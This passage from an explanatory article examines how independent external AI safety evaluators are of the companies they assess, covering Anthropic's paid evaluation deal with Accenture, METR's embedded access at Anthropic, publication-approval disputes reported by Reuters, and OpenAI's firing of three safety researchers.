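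Reuters reported that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, weeks after Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

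### Who can send the evaluator away?

More than 100 researchers signed a public letter on 18 September that set minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under those conditions, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

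Accenture has much other business with Anthropic. The two set up a joint business group in December 2025, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, and it has a reputation to protect. But a harsh report could damage a product that its own consultants help to sell.

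Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The Straits Times reports that the company wants the money to come eventually from pooled or government sources. METR avoids the problem of fees by raising its own money, and says it received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

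An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the technology company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research have described their own experience of this from investigating the Hugging Face breach. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing, editing and redacting the report.

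Employees depend on the company too. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with that investigation. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, he thinks the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

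Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while bank inspectors work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot send away, and that can order the bank to change.
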